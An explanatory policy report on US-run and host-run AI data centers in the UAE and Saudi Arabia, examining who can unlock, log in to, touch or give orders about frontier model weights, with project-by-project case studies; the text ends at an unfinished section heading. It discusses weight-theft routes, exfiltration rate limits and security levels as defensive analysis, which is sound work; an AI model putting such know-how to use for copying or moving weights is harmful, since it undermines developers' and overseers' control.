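# US-Operated and Host-Operated AI Data Centers Abroad: Who Holds the Model Weights

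## What weight custody means, and which parts of a data center decide it

AI data centers are large buildings full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. US companies already use some abroad. In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build more in those countries, large enough for the most advanced models.

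Several parties may control parts of such a site. A sovereign firm, a company owned or controlled by the local state or its rulers, may own the land and the building. A hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft or Oracle that runs cloud data centers at very large scale, may run the machines. A US laboratory may own the model that runs on them. The host state, the country where the data center stands, makes the law that applies inside it. When a US model runs at such a site, who holds its weights?

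### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, stored as a set of files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organization, argued that weights matter more than most other parts of an AI system because they contain the product of all the data, computing and improvements in method that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense. They still need chips to run the model, at a cost RAND then put below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). They also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

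Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the copying, and cannot undo it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that weights a developer publishes on purpose cannot be recalled either. Websites can take a file down, but anyone who has already stored it can keep running and sharing it, and the developer cannot make them install a fix or stop them from removing the safeguards. The same is true of a stolen copy, and a thief does not face the legal and commercial pressures that give a legitimate developer some reason to be careful.

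Legal title therefore settles less than it would for a machine or a building. It helps to keep four things apart:

- Ownership is the legal right to the weights, which normally stays with the laboratory that trained them.
- Operation is the day-to-day running of the machines and their software.
- Jurisdiction is the power of a state's courts, police and ministries to give binding orders to the people and companies at the site.
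- Weight custody is the practical ability to use, copy, move or withhold the weights, whoever owns them in law.

Custody may also be divided, because copying the weights and withholding them are separate powers. A utility can stop a model from running by cutting the electricity, but it cannot read the weights. A technician with the right login may be able to copy the whole model but have no say in whether the site stays open.

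### The layers of a site

The lowest layer is the land and the shell, the building without its computers. Whoever controls it decides who enters the site. This gives no direct access to the weights, but physical attacks have to start here. RAND's list of such attacks ranges from planting a small device to an armed break-in and a military takeover. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for sites that must withstand the most capable states, therefore begins with construction. It calls for rooms that follow the US intelligence community's specification for handling secret material, with entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another.

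Damage to power or cooling systems can stop a model from running without bringing anyone closer to a copy of it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper with funding from Google's charitable arm, notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. It describes the Iranian drone strikes of March 1, 2026, which damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East and interrupted their power.

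The network links the machines to each other and the site to the outside world. A party that controls the outside line can cut it and can record any unencrypted traffic. The line is also the obvious route for taking out a stolen copy of the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how much data can leave the part of the site that holds them.

The chips and servers sit above these, in a room or section called the data hall. The weights are in use here, and a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, says that weights stay in chip memory persistently, in large contiguous blocks. It counts physical access to the hardware as one of three ways an attacker could obtain the raw data. Thiergart and colleagues add that the protections now sold for AI chips do not cover physical attack.

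The next two layers, the control plane and the encryption keys, depend much less on who owns the building. The control plane is the software that starts, stops, configures and updates the machines, and the people who run it may be on another continent. Some of them will have administrator access, which lets them change software, read memory or alter logs. The keys decrypt the stored weights, so someone who steals a disk but lacks the key can't read the weights on it. An operator may keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

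The model is the top layer, and customers reach it through an interface. A customer who sends questions does not have custody, since only the answers leave the machine. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so an operator can place the weights behind software that resists copying. RAND also counts attempts to imitate a model from its answers as attacks. These can be made from anywhere the service is available, so the data center's location matters little.

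### Four tests of custody

The layers reduce to four questions. These questions are an aid to analysis and have no legal force, but they apply to any site, whatever its contracts call the parties.

1. Who can unlock the weights? This means control of the keys, including the power to make a security module use them.
2. Who can log in? This covers anyone with administrator access, from inside the building or from abroad.
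3. Who can touch the machines? Technicians, guards, contractors and visitors may all come within reach of them.
4. Who can give orders to those people? Employers can, and so can any state with the power to arrest, fine or prosecute them.

**Example: a US-run hall in a locally owned building**

Suppose a local firm owns a building and a US company runs the machines and cloud software in one of its data halls, making it a US-operated site. The US company keeps the keys and the control plane in the United States, so the first two tests point to US staff. Local contractors replace failed parts in the hall, so the result of the third test is mixed. On the fourth test, an engineer in Seattle answers to her employer and to US law, while a technician in the hall also answers to his employer, but the host state's police can reach him in person.

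At a host-operated site, the local firm also runs the machines and software, using imported US chips. The firm may satisfy the second and third tests outright, and the first too unless the laboratory has found a way to keep the keys elsewhere. The laboratory must then decide whether to send its weights there at all.

The fourth test concerns jurisdiction. Brookings notes that governments may have lawful powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that do not always match US interests. The effect of such an order depends on what its recipient can access. A local manager who has neither a key nor a login can surrender the machines but cannot by himself produce a readable copy of the model.

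RAND treats the kinds of attack as largely independent paths to the weights. It warns that spending more on software defenses does not make up for weak physical security or for an employee who takes a bribe.

### How large a model is, and how many copies a site holds

Laboratories rarely disclose the size of their leading models, so these figures are illustrative. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB), at one byte per parameter and 2 TB at two bytes. Either version fits on a portable drive.

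The machines are much larger than the model. The chip maker NVIDIA lists its GB300 NVL72 rack with 72 AI chips, each with 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

72 × 288 GB = 20,736 GB, or about 20.7 TB

NVIDIA's table lists the total as 20 TB. One rack could therefore hold as many as 20 copies of the model if its memory held nothing else. Operators need much of that memory for users' requests, so they would fit fewer. A site with 100,000 of these chips has about 1,400 racks (100,000 ÷ 72 = 1,389), so even one copy per rack would mean about 1,400 copies in use at once, any one of which would be enough for a thief.

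The size of the weights does help the defender on the network. NVIDIA gives each chip in the rack a connection of 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, 1 TB (8,000 gigabits) of weights takes ten seconds to cross the data hall. If the operator limits the outside line to one megabit per second, the same files take about 93 days to leave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights and the predictability of a model's traffic as the defender's two main advantages. The attacker's advantage is that users expect to make an enormous number of calls to the model every day, which can hide a slow leak.

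Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how well a limit on outgoing data works in practice. Some thought it extremely useful, with little loss of service, while others thought it ineffective and damaging to legitimate use. Such a limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive. *Verifying LLM Inference* excludes physical theft from its scope, which is a major exclusion for a data center in another country.

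### Training sites, inference sites and published weights

The work a site does also affects what is at risk. A training site produces weights, while an inference site runs a finished model to answer queries. Brookings sees a stronger technical case for placing inference abroad, because users notice delay and a nearby site reduces it. Training is far less tied to location, although cheap energy, quick permits and Gulf capital may still draw it overseas.

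An inference site needs the finished weights and relatively little else from the laboratory. A training site will usually hold successive saved versions of the weights, the training code and much of the laboratory's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats that know-how as a separate problem. Weights are a digital object that an operator can lock away, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can pass some of it on. The four tests do not fully capture the loss of know-how.

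Inference sites are harder to seal off, because customers need to reach them at all hours. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a network with no outside connection for development, training and a laboratory's internal use. It does not cover service to the public, which is the main technical reason for building near foreign users. RAND had concluded that more research was needed before a model could serve customers under the strictest protection. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that a model that a company uses only internally is probably no easier to steal than one it offers to the public, and may be harder.

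All of this applies only to closed weights, which the developer keeps private. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. RAND excludes such models from its study because guarding one copy of a public file has no value. A host-operated site that runs Llama 4 may raise questions about its chips and how the host uses them, but not about custody of Meta's weights. If the local firm trains the published model further and keeps the result private, custody matters again, but the weights at risk are the local firm's.

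Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best published ones. If that gap holds, a stolen copy loses much of its advantage within about a year. Custody then matters most for the newest models, and a laboratory could reduce its exposure by sending only older ones abroad.

### Security levels, and how secure weights are now

RAND's 2024 study, the usual benchmark for weight security, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop.

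| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND would require |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, a cloud provider's ordinary data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, guards and visitor logs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, tight control over access, sweeps for hidden devices |
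| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output built into hardware, protection of weights during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. The task force behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The task force plans to defend against operations comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's experts agreed less about the upper levels than about the lower ones. Some believed that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top state.

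Present practice appears to fall well short of the top of the scale. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. They cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services.

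As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model was permanently leaked, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. These statements are compatible because a leak is not necessarily a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is also limited evidence that none has occurred, since many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the public never hears of most attacks by well-resourced states.

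Suspicion of state interest has grown since then. In October 2026 US agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He is charged under a federal recording law. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said staff had long complained of lax controls. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working.

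RAND's scale is limited, especially for sites abroad, because most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that takes the weights in secret. RAND cautioned that organizations will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A host state doesn't need to evade the guards if it can send police into the site or summon the local staff. A site might therefore score well against foreign spies and still do poorly on the fourth test.

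## How US-operated and host-operated sites divide the work

Gulf data centers that use US chips differ mainly in how much of the site a US company runs. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares four large projects using official documents, company announcements and press reports. At one end of the range, a US company runs the cloud and a local firm provides the building. At the other, the local firm owns and runs everything, and US companies are only suppliers.

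Two sovereign firms appear in most of these projects. The government of the United Arab Emirates effectively controls G42, the country's leading AI company. Humain, its Saudi counterpart, launched in May 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company.

The table updates three of Chavez's four cases to late November 2026 and adds three more, ordered roughly from most to least US control. His fourth case is Stargate UAE, a campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. US companies expect to run the AI systems there. "Inferred" marks a reasonable reading of what the companies have said, and "undisclosed" marks a point they have not settled publicly.

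| Arrangement | Building | Chips | Control plane | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's own region (Amazon and Microsoft in Saudi Arabia) | Undisclosed | The hyperscaler (inferred) | The hyperscaler | Those the hyperscaler offers; which weights it keeps in the country is undisclosed |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud inside G42 data centers | G42 | Microsoft runs them; owner undisclosed | Microsoft | G42's applications and Microsoft's services; which closed weights are on site is undisclosed |
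| Amazon–Humain AI Zone, Riyadh | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Amazon, according to Chavez; later wording is less clear | Humain's models, and other companies' models through Amazon; full list undisclosed |
| xAI–Humain data center (planned) | Undisclosed | Nvidia chips; owner undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, including whether the weights of xAI's Grok will be there |
| Humain's "AI factories" and own cloud | Humain; at the Oxagon campus, DataVolt | Humain; at Oxagon, probably the tenant (inferred) | Humain; at Oxagon, probably the tenant (inferred) | Saudi national models and customers' workloads; full list undisclosed |
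| G42's own systems | G42 | G42 (inferred) | G42 (inferred) | Undisclosed |

### Regions that US companies run themselves

A cloud region is a group of data centers that serves one area. In its own region, a hyperscaler operates the machines and the control plane, and no local firm needs a login to keep the service running. The hyperscaler may still rent the building, buy power from a local utility and hire local contractors.

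Saudi Arabia expected two new regions of this kind at the end of 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) planned to open its first region in the country in December, at a cost of more than $5.3 billion, according to the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026). Microsoft promised customers access to its region, Saudi Arabia East, in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November*, 2026). A Microsoft executive told the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية, 2026) that the region would have three data centers with independent infrastructure.

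Microsoft's public list still marked its Saudi region "coming soon" on November 28, according to *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026) ("Is Azure available in Saudi Arabia yet?"), a status page from آيفينيكس, a software company with Saudi clients. The company cautions that this doesn't prove a delay, because such lists often change only on the day a region opens. It also reports that Google already runs a region in Dammam and Oracle runs two, in Jeddah and Riyadh. Customers billed in the kingdom buy Google's service through a local reseller, CNTXT, but reselling alone doesn't give CNTXT access to the machines.

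More US-run capacity is likely to follow. The Reuters report *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (Arab News, 2026) says the money will go mainly to cloud infrastructure and AI.

A customer in Riyadh can send a question through a Saudi account to a model whose weights are in Europe or the United States, so we can't infer where a particular model is from the fact that a cloud region is open. Microsoft had published no list of services for its Saudi region by late November, according to آيفينيكس. The newest US models may therefore be available in Saudi Arabia for some time before any copy of their weights is stored there.

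### Microsoft's cloud inside G42 data centers

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion minority investment in G42, and G42 agreed to move key parts of its infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. G42 owns and operates the data centers, and Microsoft runs the Azure machines and software inside them as an enclave, a separate area that Microsoft controls. In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility under this partnership.

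The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Both governments had input, but Chavez describes it as an agreement between the two companies. The text is unpublished, so outsiders know its terms only from public statements and press reports. Besides the enclave, three reported points bear on custody:

- Microsoft has said that it considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of the site, both physically and in software. Whether Microsoft built it is undisclosed.
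- A joint Microsoft–G42 compliance committee should meet every quarter to review risks and check that both sides are keeping their commitments.
- The agreement allows for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, which gives Microsoft a remedy outside the UAE's courts.

Of these measures, only the vault would make the weights harder to copy. A committee that meets four times a year may notice that access rules have loosened, but it will not catch a technician copying the weights. Arbitrators can award money only after a breach, and the penalties fall on the companies that signed the agreement. If the UAE government itself ordered access to the enclave, it is unclear whether Microsoft would have any claim under the agreement, or against whom.

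The enclave matters more for custody than any of the three. If only Microsoft's staff can log in to the machines, G42 has a landlord's powers but no direct way to get readable weights. There is no public information on who repairs the machines inside the enclave or whether G42's staff may enter it.

### The Amazon–Humain AI Zone

AWS and Humain announced the AI Zone in May 2025 as a joint investment of more than $5 billion, in addition to Amazon's own Saudi region. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone* describes dedicated AWS servers and access to Bedrock, which offers models from several AI companies. Chavez concluded that AWS would operate the cloud software while Humain built and ran Saudi models. He found no public account of who would own the building or manage it day to day, and thought the two companies might share that work.

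An announcement published a month after Chavez's study makes the division of work less clear. In Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), AWS and Humain said they planned to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, including Nvidia's GB300 and Amazon's own Trainium chips. This could mean that Humain's staff will manage some of the machines, or only that Humain will look after the building while AWS does the rest. Humain would also join a program for companies that resell AWS services, which suggests that AWS remains the cloud operator. Chavez's reading still seems the better one, but the companies have not confirmed it.

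The difference matters to the owners of the models on Bedrock. If AWS alone runs the machines, they rely on AWS much as they do in Virginia or Ireland, apart from the location. If Humain's staff have administrator access too, the owners are also trusting a Saudi state company with their weights.

The project's scale is uncertain too. By September 2026 AWS and Humain were promising up to 50 megawatts (MW) in the AI Zone by 2028, according to MCIT. Spread over 150,000 chips, that would leave about 333 watts for each:

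50,000,000 watts ÷ 150,000 = 333 watts

Humain's latest order, 14 MW for about 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips, works out to about 2,300 watts per chip. Trainium chips may need less, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the 50 MW covers only part of the original plan, or that the plan has shrunk.

US companies will also host some Saudi models. MCIT says that ALLaM, Humain's Arabic language model, will soon be available on Bedrock, and the Microsoft executive told Al-Eqtisadiah that Microsoft would offer it too. If Humain keeps a version of the model private and a US company hosts it, that company has practical custody of Saudi weights.

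### xAI's planned site with Humain

The plan by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the least clear of the six. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) says xAI and Humain will together "design, build, and operate" data centers in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN (2025) called the deal a framework agreement. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that the site would use Nvidia chips. Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Musk put the first phase at 50 MW.

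"Together" could mean that xAI runs the machines and Humain the building, which would make the site US-operated, or that staff from both companies have administrator access. xAI also said it would deploy its Grok models across Saudi Arabia and connect them to Humain's own software platform, but it could do both from data centers in the United States, so these plans don't establish where the weights will be.

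Humain also owns part of xAI. TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain* reported in February 2026 that Humain had invested $3 billion. Its stake was due to convert into shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was taking over xAI. A minority shareholder has no right to a copy of the company's models, but the stake may give Humain some influence when the two sides negotiate who runs the site.

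In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced 50 MW of computing capacity for a US customer they did not name. Musk's first phase is the same size, which is weak evidence that the customer is xAI, because AWS has also promised 50 MW for the AI Zone and the Dutch company Nebius has reserved 50 MW at another site.

### Humain's own data centers

Humain and Nvidia announced their first "AI factories" in May 2025, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips and a planned capacity of 500 MW. Saudi officials described the site as a sovereign asset for training national models. Chavez expected Humain to own and operate the whole system, with Nvidia supplying chips and software, and judged that this arrangement gave the host state more autonomy than any of his other three cases.

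Some of Humain's capacity is now in use. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, written during a trade fair in Riyadh in September 2026, reported that the company had opened a cloud on Nvidia's B300 chips, which Humain said government bodies and businesses were already using. A second system, on AMD chips, was also running. The US software company Adobe planned to move some of its AI work to Humain, on Qualcomm chips. That work is captioning data for the region, which carries much less risk than storing a leading model's weights on Humain's machines.

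The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that about 6,000 B300 chips (14 MW) will go to Humain's cloud from the end of 2026. About 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips (70 MW) should follow from mid-2027. Of that 70 MW, 50 MW is for the unnamed US customer, subject to final agreements.

**Example: the unnamed customer's 50 MW**

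Suppose the customer is an AI laboratory that wants to run its newest model on these chips. If the laboratory's own staff run the machines and Humain supplies the building and power, this part of the site is US-operated, even though Humain bought the chips. If Humain runs the machines and the laboratory only rents computing time, that part is host-operated, and the laboratory has to decide whether to send its weights to machines that Humain's staff can log in to. The public descriptions are consistent with both arrangements.

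DataVolt, a digital infrastructure company, will own and operate the site of Humain's planned campus in Oxagon, part of the Neom development on the Red Sea, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW, starting in late 2027. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* says that Nebius expects to install Nvidia-powered machines there to serve its own customers worldwide. Nebius would probably control the software on those machines, and Humain might have no login to them.

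Humain's targets are far larger than the projects described so far. It wants 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 84 MW in the Nvidia plan is about 5 percent of the 2027 target. Humain has other suppliers and projects, so this comparison understates its plans, but most of the capacity targeted for 2027 still has no publicly named user.

The company is also seeking money from outside its shareholders. In January 2026, HUMAIN and Infra (2026) announced non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion from Infra, the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund, to finance up to 250 MW. The first loans followed in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). They provide up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 MW and up to $373 million for power connections that could serve 1 GW. Humain is also seeking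 an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data center fund, subject to regulatory approval.

Nexithon Technologies says Aramco, the state oil company, holds 49 percent of Humain, while The National and other outlets describe the PIF as its owner. Either way, the Saudi state controls the company. New lenders and investors would share the financial risk without getting access to the machines.

### G42's own systems

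G42 also runs AI systems without Microsoft, but little is publicly known about them. According to Chavez, the assurance agreement and the 2024 export approval appear to cover only the areas that Microsoft operates. They seem to exclude G42 projects that use other technology and some that use Microsoft's technology but are not run by Microsoft. The amount of computing could be large, since about a fifth of the chips in a reported US–UAE plan would go to systems that G42 operates.

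G42 may therefore be only the landlord in one hall and have full control of the machines in the next. A laboratory considering a G42 site would need to know which hall would house its weights and who held the logins there.

### Territory and nationality

The operator's identity also affects which governments can give it orders. International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies two of them to data centers.

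A state may regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there (the territorial principle), so Saudi Arabia can make rules for every data center in the kingdom, whoever runs it. A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle), so the United States can give Microsoft orders about machines the company runs in Abu Dhabi.

This gives Washington legal authority over US-operated sites. It could require a US operator to keep records of large customers, check how they use the machines or cut off some customers. The operator can often carry out such an order remotely through the control plane. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. Richardson and colleagues point out that this kind of authority applies to chips already installed abroad,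 so it complements export controls, which usually apply before chips leave the country.

Both principles can apply at once. If Washington ordered AWS to stop serving a customer in Riyadh and a Saudi ministry ordered it to continue, AWS could obey Washington from the United States within minutes. The Saudi authorities could then fine the local business, question its staff or enter the building. Richardson and colleagues note that a legal claim gives a state actual control only if the state can enforce it, the company cooperates and no agreement between governments blocks it.

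Chavez warns that without clear legal terms, the host's sovereignty over the physical site may override US influence. This puts the service and equipment at serious risk, along with the weights if anyone within the host's reach can unlock them.

The US government has much less control over a host-operated site. It can still give orders to US citizens who work there and to US suppliers such as Nvidia, but it can't give orders to the operator on the basis of nationality. The Nebius plan at Oxagon would involve a third government. If Nebius runs the machines, the Netherlands could claim jurisdiction over it, while the United States would have to rely on other powers, such as conditions on the chips.

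### How much foreign capacity US companies operate

To estimate how far the nationality principle reaches, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. The data cover both planned and working sites through the third quarter of 2024.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
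|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of the total by value, because their sites tend to be expensive. Among AI projects, they operate more than half by value. If we leave out projects with no identified operator, the US share of value rises to about 75 percent (48 ÷ 64). This is a good estimate for all projects only if the unidentified operators resemble the known ones. There is little reason to think they do, because hyperscalers usually advertise their regions, while governments may not publicize their own systems.

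The study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, but many projects have no published price. It also began with a search for "sovereign compute projects", which may have favored sites with government backing. The study presents its results as an initial estimate.

The main difficulty in judging who holds the weights is the study's definition of an operator, which covers any company that runs a data center's operations or provides its cloud services. Its starting list of US operators includes AWS and Microsoft, but also Equinix, which mostly rents out space for other companies' machines. The researchers checked each case by hand, but a company can still count as an operator without administrator access to the machines that hold a model. The share of foreign capacity, by value, where a US company could control the weights is probably below 48 percent, though the data do not show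 by how much.

The figures also predate most of the Gulf arrangements. When data collection ended, Humain did not exist, and Saudi Arabia was one of five countries with both US and Chinese operators. The new Amazon and Microsoft regions should raise the US share there, but Humain's own sites would lower it if the company builds a large part of what it has announced.

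## Stargate UAE: who builds, owns and runs each layer

Stargate UAE is a group of AI data centers under construction in Abu Dhabi. G42 is paying for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the machines. The companies have published little about the layers in between, including who owns the chips and who will hold the logins.

### The campus, the cluster and the first 200 megawatts

The UAE-US AI Campus is the whole 10-square-mile site, with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Stargate UAE is the first cluster on it, with a planned capacity of 1 GW, according to the partners' joint announcement on the UAE president's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). The first stage of the cluster is two buildings of 100 MW each, which together make up 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity.

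Chavez and some news reports use the name Stargate UAE for the whole campus, which has five times the capacity of OpenAI's cluster. Readers can therefore mistake a statement about the cluster for one about the whole campus, where most of the capacity has no confirmed user.

The full campus is less certain than its first cluster. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE will probably spread the later phases over several sites because of the war with Iran, but they expected the first cluster to go ahead where it is (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

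### Progress and cost

Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, is building the cluster. Land clearing began in June 2025, and two buildings were partly complete by November, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers. G42 (2025) said in October that the project had already ordered all the equipment with long delivery times. Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, later said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that both buildings were closed in within about a year of the announcement, with equipment on the roofs and installation under way inside.

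The expected completion date of the first phase has slipped slightly. In December 2025 Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, expected it to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). By September 2026 Khazna was promising the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the phase as almost finished in October.

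None of the partners appears to have announced an opening by late November. Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 23, still listed current capacity as zero and projected 200 MW for December 1. The zero is weak evidence that nothing was running, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site was a year old by then.

Khazna hands over a building with power and cooling, so even an on-time handover would not mean that a model was running. Its customers would still need working chips, software and a copy of the model, which may take some time to put in place.

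The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that the project would cost more than $30 billion. Cabral notes that this was about 50 percent above a forecast in the $20 billion range from the spring of 2025. The article attaches the new figure to a 5 GW project, but it fits the 1 GW cluster much better. The Straits Times gives $30 billion for 1 GW, and Epoch AI projects $37.9 billion for the same capacity, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. At Epoch AI's rate, the full campus would cost about $190 billion:

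5 × $37.9 billion = $189.5 billion

Chavez had estimated only $14.4 billion in October 2025. The minister's figure came without a breakdown, so it is unclear whether the chips are included. If they are, G42's commitment to pay for the buildings may cover only a small part of the total, and someone else could own the most valuable equipment on the site.

Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the name from newer projects. The name is reportedly no longer used for the first phase of the UAE campus either, though OpenAI told them it was still making good progress there. A new name doesn't change who runs the machines, but the main public account of the companies' roles dates from May 2025, when OpenAI was still promoting Stargate as an international program.

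### The published roles

The May 2025 announcement assigned most of the roles. G42 said it would fund the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, which repeats press coverage of the launch. The table lists the layers from the ground up.

| Layer | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | G42 funds construction; Khazna builds | IEEE ComSoc; G42 |
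| Power and cooling inside the site | Khazna's own staff (inferred) | Khazna's account of its data centers in Khaleej Times |
| Network | Cisco supplies connections and security; administrator undisclosed | mohamedbinzayed.ae |
| Chips | Nvidia supplies GB300 systems; G42 is the likely owner | mohamedbinzayed.ae; Epoch AI |
| Control plane | OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster; the split between them is undisclosed | mohamedbinzayed.ae |
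| Encryption keys | Undisclosed | None |
| Models | Probably OpenAI's; which ones is undisclosed | Chavez |

SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, is a partner with no published role at the site. It belongs to the US Stargate venture alongside OpenAI and Oracle. Cabral says South Korea has also joined the project but does not explain in what capacity.

Cisco is to provide "zero-trust" security, in which users and machines have to prove their identity before they can connect, even from inside the network. This can stop an intruder on one machine from moving to others. The companies have not said who will administer the system and decide who gets access.

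### Two meanings of "operate"

The partners announced that the cluster would be "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle". Khazna's Jasmin seemed to contradict this in August 2026, when he told Khaleej Times that Khazna's own team runs its data centers and that the company does not leave this to anyone else.

The two statements are compatible if they refer to different layers. Khazna's in-house operations team of more than 230 specialists supports more than 30 data centers. The team's "command and control platform" monitors energy, cooling, equipment performance and security. It appears to be a building management system, separate from the cloud's control plane. Chavez describes the same division, with the UAE operating the facilities and US firms operating the core AI systems.

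Jasmin was speaking about Khazna's data centers in general, but he also discussed how his team would run a 100 MW site, which is the size of the two new buildings. Khazna's employees will therefore probably work there every day, whoever controls the software. The companies have not said whether those employees may enter the data halls or only the plant rooms around them.

### Who owns the chips

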